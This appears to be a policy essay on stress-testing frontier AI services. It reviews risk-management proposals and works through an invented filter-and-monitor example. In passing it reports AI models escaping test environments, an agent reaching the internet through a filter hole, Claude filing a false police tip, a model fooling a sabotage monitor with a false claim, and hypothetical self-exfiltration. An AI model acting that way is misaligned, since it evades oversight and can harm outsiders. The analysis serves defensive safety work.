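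Naming the street and the wind direction in a scenario makes the damage easier to estimate, but a bomb on that exact corner is much less likely than a similar bomb somewhere in the country. Underwriters would need to say which of these two risks they were pricing. If they priced the exact scenario, the agency would have to judge how many similar scenarios it represented.

Carpenter and colleagues warn that a misaligned model might choose certain harmful actions because people have not imagined them and so are not watching for them. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, which would limit the publication their own procedure calls for. They also warn that analysts who have imagined many disasters may become overconfident about those they have not imagined.

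### A registry of planned responses

Identifying a danger helps little without a plan for responding to it. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and neglected how companies and governments would act together if prevention fails. He cites nuclear safety as a model, though not in design-basis terms.

Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of scenarios chosen by an independent panel whose members change regularly. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts, and the participants would rehearse them. Results from drills and real incidents would be used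 to revise the scenarios.

One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but then fails to improve itself. The company might think its procedure was finished once it had secured its network, while a cloud provider unknowingly running the copy had no procedure. Comparing their plans before such an incident would reveal this gap.

Companies might file impressive plans that they can't carry out. Mengesha proposes rewarding good plans, for instance with access to public computing resources, and possibly requiring a deposit that a company loses if it fails to act when the trigger in its plan is met. The deposit might encourage companies to set vague or very high triggers. Standard forms and outside review would reduce this problem, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

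He also acknowledges that the panel could choose the wrong scenarios, that companies or officials could capture it, and that rivals may refuse to share information. He replies that a small registry with willing participants and regular exercises would still be better than none. This seems right, particularly if the drills focus on actions that many scenarios share, because a team that can do these quickly is also better prepared for an unlisted event. Such actions include cutting a model's network access, cancelling its passwords and warning the people it might have affected.

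### What developers and governments already do

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., February 2026) concludes that emerging safety practices for the most capable AI often don't match established risk management and may undermine it. Three practices nevertheless extend somewhat beyond a fixed list of dangers.

The first proposal is open-ended testing, which the EU's Code of Practice requires. It can include searching records of a model's past behaviour for anything odd, which is how Anthropic found its break-ins. Such a search can find a kind of behaviour that nobody had named, which no scenario-based method can be relied on to do.

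Testers can also get a rough idea of how much they are still missing. Suppose they record 1,000 instances of unwanted behaviour and sort them into kinds, and 12 of the kinds appear only once. The chance that the next instance will be of a new kind is then about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. It holds only if the model keeps working under similar conditions, so a developer who gave the model new tools would have to start counting again. It also doesn't indicate how bad the new kind will be.

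Developers are also beginning to write safety cases, and Anthropic's risk reports contain arguments of this sort. Bloomfield and Rushby's method lets anyone attach a doubt, which they call a defeater, to any claim, piece of evidence or step in the argument. Before finishing the case, its authors must refute each doubt or openly accept it as a residual risk, and they keep refuted doubts on file for later reviewers.

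A reviewer of the claim "the model has no internet access during this test" might add the doubt "the outside firm may have configured the network differently". If someone at Anthropic had recorded and checked that doubt, the company would probably have avoided three break-ins. Anthropic lists limitations in its risk reports, but listing them doesn't oblige anyone to resolve them.

The main danger is that people write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who study safety-critical systems, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI safety cases concentrate too much on whether a finished model is safe to release. In other industries, engineers start the case during design and maintain it until the system goes out of use. An aircraft engine is safe because of many earlier design decisions, and tests before release only add to the evidence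 of its safety. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this history a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves what has already happened. Touzet and colleagues also warn that a persuasive argument for safety can hide failures that nobody examined. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's advice that people writing a safety case should try to show that the system is unsafe.

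The third practice is planning to stop. Mengesha says the leading developers' safety frameworks firmly commit them to halting work or withholding a model if the required safeguards are missing, and name who decides. But these commitments are internal to each company and apply only to particular categories of danger.

Two decisions in 2026 show the difference between fixing a cause and removing a function. OpenAI patched the specific weaknesses its models had exploited in training, but the Hugging Face break-in still followed. Anthropic banned live internet access during internal evaluations, which should stop a model from reaching outside systems whatever its reason for trying, as long as the isolation holds. The ban also makes some tests less realistic, so Anthropic learns less about its models from them.

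Governments have also taken part. The UK AI Security Institute reported on its own test, and the US government received an early warning about the cryptographic weaknesses. Mengesha points to firmer arrangements in other fields. The International Health Regulations require countries to report warning signs of an outbreak within set times, and the IAEA has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so that nobody has to argue about terms during a crisis.

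### How well the proposals stand up to objections

Nobody can test for a danger that nobody has imagined. Sceptics of these proposals often raise this objection, and it does limit the disaster stories and the risk workbook, as their designers admit. But it applies to fewer accidents than one might expect. Before Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the GPT-4o update, somebody had noticed at least part of the problem, and the organisation did not act on it. Recording doubts and rehearsing responses would help in such cases. Guards and halt procedures don't depend on knowing the cause, so the objection hardly applies to them.

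The complaint that analysts would invent the probabilities is more damaging. Suppose a team puts the chances of three successive steps at one in 5, one in 10 and one in 20, which gives one in 1,000 overall. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be between about one in 37 and one in 27,000. Broad bands make this uncertainty easier to see but don't remove it.

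The defence is that rough numbers can still show which dangers to work on first, as when Rasmussen's study of reactors got a useful ranking from doubtful figures. But that study had records of pump and valve failures. AI analysts have much less data, and they may greatly overestimate the risk of one scenario and greatly underestimate another's, which would make the ranking wrong too. So the objection seriously weakens the disaster prices, the workbook's risk levels and the probabilistic half of Touzet and colleagues' proposal. It leaves the scenarios mostly intact, because a team can fix a weakness it found in step 3 even if the numbers in step 4 are worthless. It doesn't affect the resilience plans or the registry, which need no probabilities.

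AI also lacks the physics that lets engineers calculate how a reactor will behave. Wisakanto and colleagues compare an AI model to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Slightly worse conditions could leave the model's behaviour unchanged or alter it completely. In Anthropic's simulations of the break-ins, for example, two similar exercises gave very different results.

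This is the best argument against copying nuclear stress analysis directly. It applies most strongly to fixed pass marks for a model's behaviour, and it also weakens the workbook's second step, because nobody can calculate a model's highest plausible ability. But a developer can still measure the things around the model: how many accounts it can reach, how fast a connection carries data, and how long staff take to shut it down. Where there is no theory, developers can run experiments under many conditions, though they can't safely infer what would happen under conditions between the ones they tested.

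The last objection is that a second list may falsely reassure people, just as the first does. A company could announce that it had studied fifty extreme scenarios, and its managers might then worry less about those it had not studied. Mengesha raises this concern about the registry, and Carpenter and colleagues raise it about their underwriters. A polished safety case carries the same risk. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for any of these proposals.

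AI developers could publish their weaknesses without claiming a pass, as in the European stress tests. For example, a developer could state which safeguard's loss would leave it the least time to respond. Readers would be less likely to mistake such a report for a certificate. Publishing it would also embarrass the company, so developers would probably do so only if the law required it, or at least if they knew their rivals were doing the same.

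The table rates what each method could find if people carried it out well.

| Method | Greater severity | New combinations | Lost safeguards | Unknown hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state planning and guards (Bloomfield and Rushby) | Partly | Partly | Yes | No, but can limit the harm |
| Fixed cases with risk modelling (Touzet and colleagues) | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the model includes them | No |
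| Risk workbook (Wisakanto and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, mainly pairs | Partly | A few, through its structured list |
| Priced disaster stories (Carpenter and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only what a writer can imagine |
| Registry of responses (Mengesha) | Partly | Partly | Yes, through drills | No, but can limit the harm |
| Open-ended testing | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Yes, if they appear during the search |
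| Safety case with recorded doubts | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Halt procedures | No | No | Yes, through drills | No, but can limit the harm |

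## A worked stress analysis of an AI service

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks online for a million people. The company has tested the model for dangerous capabilities, added the safeguards its framework requires, and released it. An analyst now applies the method of the European stress tests by making conditions worse and then assuming that a safeguard is gone. All the numbers about this service are invented, but the response times of OpenAI and Anthropic, included for scale, are real.

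### The claim and its normal case

The analyst first needs a claim more specific than "our service is safe," so that a result could contradict it. The company claims that if it loses a safeguard, it will halt the service before the chance of serious harm (someone being killed or badly injured) passes 10%.

The service has two safeguards. A filter blocks harmful requests before the model acts on them. A monitor then reads whatever gets through and sends suspicious conversations to human reviewers, who can close the account. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes blocking and monitoring as two of the company's own layers of protection, along with training models to behave well and isolating them in sandboxes.

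On a normal day people make 10 harmful attempts. The filter misses 1% of them, and the monitor misses 10% of those.

uncaught attempts per day = 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01

So one attempt gets past both safeguards about every 100 days. If one uncaught attempt in 1,000 leads to serious harm, the company should expect serious harm about once every 274 years.

The monitor also flags 90 harmless conversations a day, and the reviewers, who work around the clock, can check 250 alerts a day. Neither fact affects the result above, so a safety report could easily leave both out.

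### One change at a time

| Change (invented) | Attempts per day | Filter misses | Monitor misses | Uncaught per day | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1% | 10% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Many more attempts | 500 | 1% | 10% | 0.5 | 50 times |
| Filter mostly fails | 10 | 80% | 10% | 0.8 | 80 times |
| Reviewers check only 50 alerts a day | 10 | 1% | 50% | 0.05 | 5 times |

In the last row the monitor still flags 90% of the harmful attempts that reach it, but reviewers look at only 50 of about 90 alerts, so they catch about half.

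Losing the filter does the most damage, but even then the company should expect serious harm only about once every three and a half years. An analyst who looked only at these results might conclude that the service can survive any single failure.

However, one of these changes can cause the others. Someone who finds a way past the filter may share it, which brings more attempts and can overwhelm the reviewers. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook this kind of dependence.

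### Losing the filter

The analyst now assumes that the filter misses 80% of harmful attempts, whatever the cause. It might be a jailbreak that spreads online or a faulty software update. Attempts rise to 500 a day, and 400 of them reach the monitor. The monitor flags 360 of these plus the usual 90 harmless conversations, but reviewers can check only 250 of the 450 alerts. If they choose at random, they find 200 of the 400 harmful attempts and miss the other 200.

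500 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 200 uncaught attempts per day

This is 20,000 times the normal case. To find the cliff edge, the analyst holds the filter's miss rate at 80% and varies the number of attempts.

| Attempts per day (invented) | Reach the monitor | Alerts | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 162 | 8 |
| 200 | 160 | 234 | 16 |
| 300 | 240 | 306 | 64 |
| 400 | 320 | 378 | 130 |
| 500 | 400 | 450 | 200 |

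When attempts rise by half, from 200 to 300 a day, the number uncaught quadruples. The edge is at about 222 attempts a day, when alerts reach the 250 that reviewers can check. Another hundred attempts adds 8 uncaught ones below that point and nearly 70 well above it.

Losing the filter produces the cliff edge, although it is the reviewers who become overloaded. With the filter working, overloading them would take almost 18,000 harmful attempts a day.

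### Time to harm and time to halt

With 200 uncaught attempts a day, the company should expect serious harm every five days on average. But the first case could come much sooner. If harms happen at random, and follow immediately from the attempt, the chance of at least one within t days is

1 − e^(−0.2t)

This reaches 10% after about 13 hours, so the company has that long to notice the problem, decide what to do and halt the service.

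The service's current plan is far too slow. Reviewers close accounts one at a time, and a manager reads the totals only once a week, so the company could take seven days to notice a problem. Executives then need a day to decide, and engineers need an hour to shut the service down. After about eight days, the chance of serious harm is 80%.

Real companies' response times vary widely. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output on OpenAI's research systems within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop a job. For the stages before that decision, TechSpot reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and to pause the activity if staff can't dismiss the alert as false within another 30 minutes.

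An incident on 20 September 2026 illustrates those stages. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) reports that an agent in training got through a hole in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert some 12 minutes after the first question got through, and an employee acknowledged it within another three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and employees shut it down manually roughly two and a half hours after the alert. The shutdown came about two hours later than OpenAI's target, although the alert had come earlier than its target.

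The false police tip went unreported for much longer, 81 days. Claude submitted it on 18 July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

These incidents were very different from the invented one, but the response times can still be applied to it.

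| If the invented company's whole response took | Real event with that timing | Uncaught attempts | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | OpenAI's halt, after the order | 0.1 | Under 0.01% |
| 1 hour | OpenAI's targets for alert and pause, plus the halt | 8 | 0.8% |
| 2.7 hours | OpenAI's incident of 20 September | 23 | 2% |
| 8 days | None (the invented plan) | 1,600 | 80% |
| 81 days | The false tip, until Anthropic told the police | 16,200 | Almost certain |

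Cutting this company's shutdown time from an hour to 35 seconds would hardly help, because it would save only about an hour out of eight days. With Anthropic's break-ins, too, most of the delay came before the company started looking. The earliest of the first three it found dated from April, about three months before Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day because of what it found.

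### Failures that stay hidden

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. An evident failure, such as a flat tyre, is noticeable in normal use. A hidden failure goes unnoticed until someone needs the broken part. Examples are a flat spare tyre and a refinery valve that has stuck open but that nobody has tried to close. The failure of the automatic stop at OpenAI in September was hidden.

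Whether the invented company notices the loss of the filter depends on what it counts. With only 10 attempts a day, the loss raises the number of alerts from about 90 to 97, a change nobody would spot. But the harmful attempts that reviewers confirm rise from one every 11 days to seven a day, so a manager who tracked them would see the problem almost at once.

A broken monitor is harder to spot. If it stops flagging harmful attempts, the reviewers have none to confirm, and the service looks safe. The company could send known test attempts through both safeguards every hour and check how many each one catches. This would reveal most ordinary breakdowns, but not a new jailbreak unless the tests happened to use it.

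Searches for problems can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search for break-ins relied on an AI agent and missed a set of records from tests with internet access. Staff found those records, which included the January break-in, in August while gathering material for METR. In Philadelphia, the tip website had marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. That kept the harm small, but it also left the police with no reason to complain to Anthropic.

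Regular testing limits how long a hidden failure can last. If a safeguard breaks λ times a year on average, and staff test it every T years and repair it immediately, then

share of time out of order ≈ λT / 2

because it breaks, on average, halfway between two tests. An automatic stop that breaks once in four years would be out of order about 12% of the time with yearly tests, and about 1% with monthly ones.

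Engineers can also design a safeguard so that its failure is obvious. OpenAI says Control Room stops model output if Control Room itself goes down, so staff would notice an outage quickly. The drawback is that a fault in the safeguard interrupts people's work.

Training can do the opposite and turn an evident failure into a hidden one. The engineer in MIRI's essay points out that developers who train a model to pass tests for deception may also be training it to deceive better. If so, the model passes the tests but is still deceptive.

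### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy (invented) | Uncaught per day, normal | Uncaught per day, filter lost | Time to halt | Chance of serious harm before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 200 | 8 days | 80% |
| Filter normally misses 0.5% | 0.005 | 200 | 8 days | 80% |
| Twice as many reviewers | 0.01 | 40 | 8 days | 27% |
| Automatic halt | 0.01 | 200 | 3 hours | 2.5% |

Improving the filter halves the number that the company would most like to publish, but it doesn't help once the filter is lost. Doubling the number of reviewers removes the cliff edge at 500 attempts a day because they can then check all 450 alerts, but eight days is still too long.

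The automatic halt switches off the assistant's riskiest features when reviewers confirm five harmful attempts within 24 hours. After the filter fails, they confirm about eight an hour, so the count reaches five in about 36 minutes. The analyst allows the rest of the three hours for delays in review. In normal use, a false halt would be extremely rare.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster system built for the company's own tests, a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Close monitoring can use a lot of computing power, though. TechSpot puts the figure for OpenAI's monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

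The invented company chooses the automatic halt, but the halt could itself be out of order when the filter fails. With monthly tests, the chance of serious harm is

0.99 × 2.5% + 0.01 × 80% ≈ 3.3%

With yearly tests it is about 12%, which is over the company's limit. So the monthly test has to be part of the remedy.

The analyst then notes that the halt also depends on the monitor to flag harmful attempts, and a trick that fools the filter might fool the monitor too. A model's false claim that its surroundings were simulated has fooled Anthropic's sabotage monitor. If the monitor missed 99% of harmful attempts, reviewers would see only about four a day. The halt would probably take a day or more to trigger, and by then the chance of serious harm would be at least a third. The company's claim is false in this case, and will be until the company adds a trigger that doesn't depend on the monitor,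 such as complaints from outsiders or a limit on what new accounts can do.

The least certain input is probably the guess that one uncaught attempt in 1,000 leads to serious harm. If the true figure were one in 10,000, the company would have about five days to respond, and its old plan, the weekly report, would still be too slow. If it were one in 100, the company would have little more than an hour, and even the new plan would be too slow. Replacing the weekly report is therefore the right decision anywhere in this range, even though the 3.3% figure is unreliable.

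### Who accepts what remains

If the company loses its filter once a year, and no trick defeats the monitor too, the residual risk is nearly 4% a year, including the small risk from normal days. This is within the company's own limit, but that doesn't make it acceptable. The engineer in MIRI's essay estimates, very roughly, that well-run American oil and gas companies routinely accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one death from any single source. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission. Astronauts know the risk and volunteer, but many of the people this service could harm have never used it.

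Someone still has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses that risk and advises the company's leaders, who can reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions. These arrangements come from the April 2025 framework, which OpenAI has since been revising. Touzet and colleagues want a regulator to decide, with policymakers choosing how much risk is tolerable. This seems better when most of the danger falls on people outside the company, who can at least vote for those who set the limit.

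It also requires the company to state its residual risk as a figure. The engineer wrote in late 2025 that, as far as they knew, no major AI company had published anything like a concrete estimate of this risk. In a short statement, the invented company could say that its chief executive accepts a risk of nearly 4% a year, that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and that the company has no adequate protection yet against a trick that defeats both the filter and the monitor.

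### A checklist for judging a stress analysis

- Did the company fix its claim and pass mark before it saw the results?
- Did the analysts keep worsening the conditions until something failed, and do they name what failed first?
- Did they let one failure cause others?
- Did they assume the loss of every safeguard in turn, including the ones that the remedy depends on?
- Did they measure the time to notice, decide and halt in a surprise drill, or copy it from a plan?
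- When did staff last test each safeguard that they rarely use?
- Would the choice of remedy survive a tenfold error in the weakest guess?
- Who accepted the residual risk, and could the people exposed to it object?

After an analysis done for show, the company usually buys no equipment, rewrites no procedure and delays no release. The analysts may also report that the system survived every condition, which means only that they stopped too early. The completion date is another clue, because an analysis finished after a launch can't have influenced it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

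Any estimate that falls just inside the limit deserves a careful look. In oil and gas, the engineer says, companies typically try every option, often including motivated reasoning, before they accept a risk rating that could shut down a plant. If the invented company had first guessed that one uncaught attempt in 100 leads to serious harm, then changed the guess to one in 1,000 after seeing that its halt was too slow, a reader should ask what evidence prompted the change.
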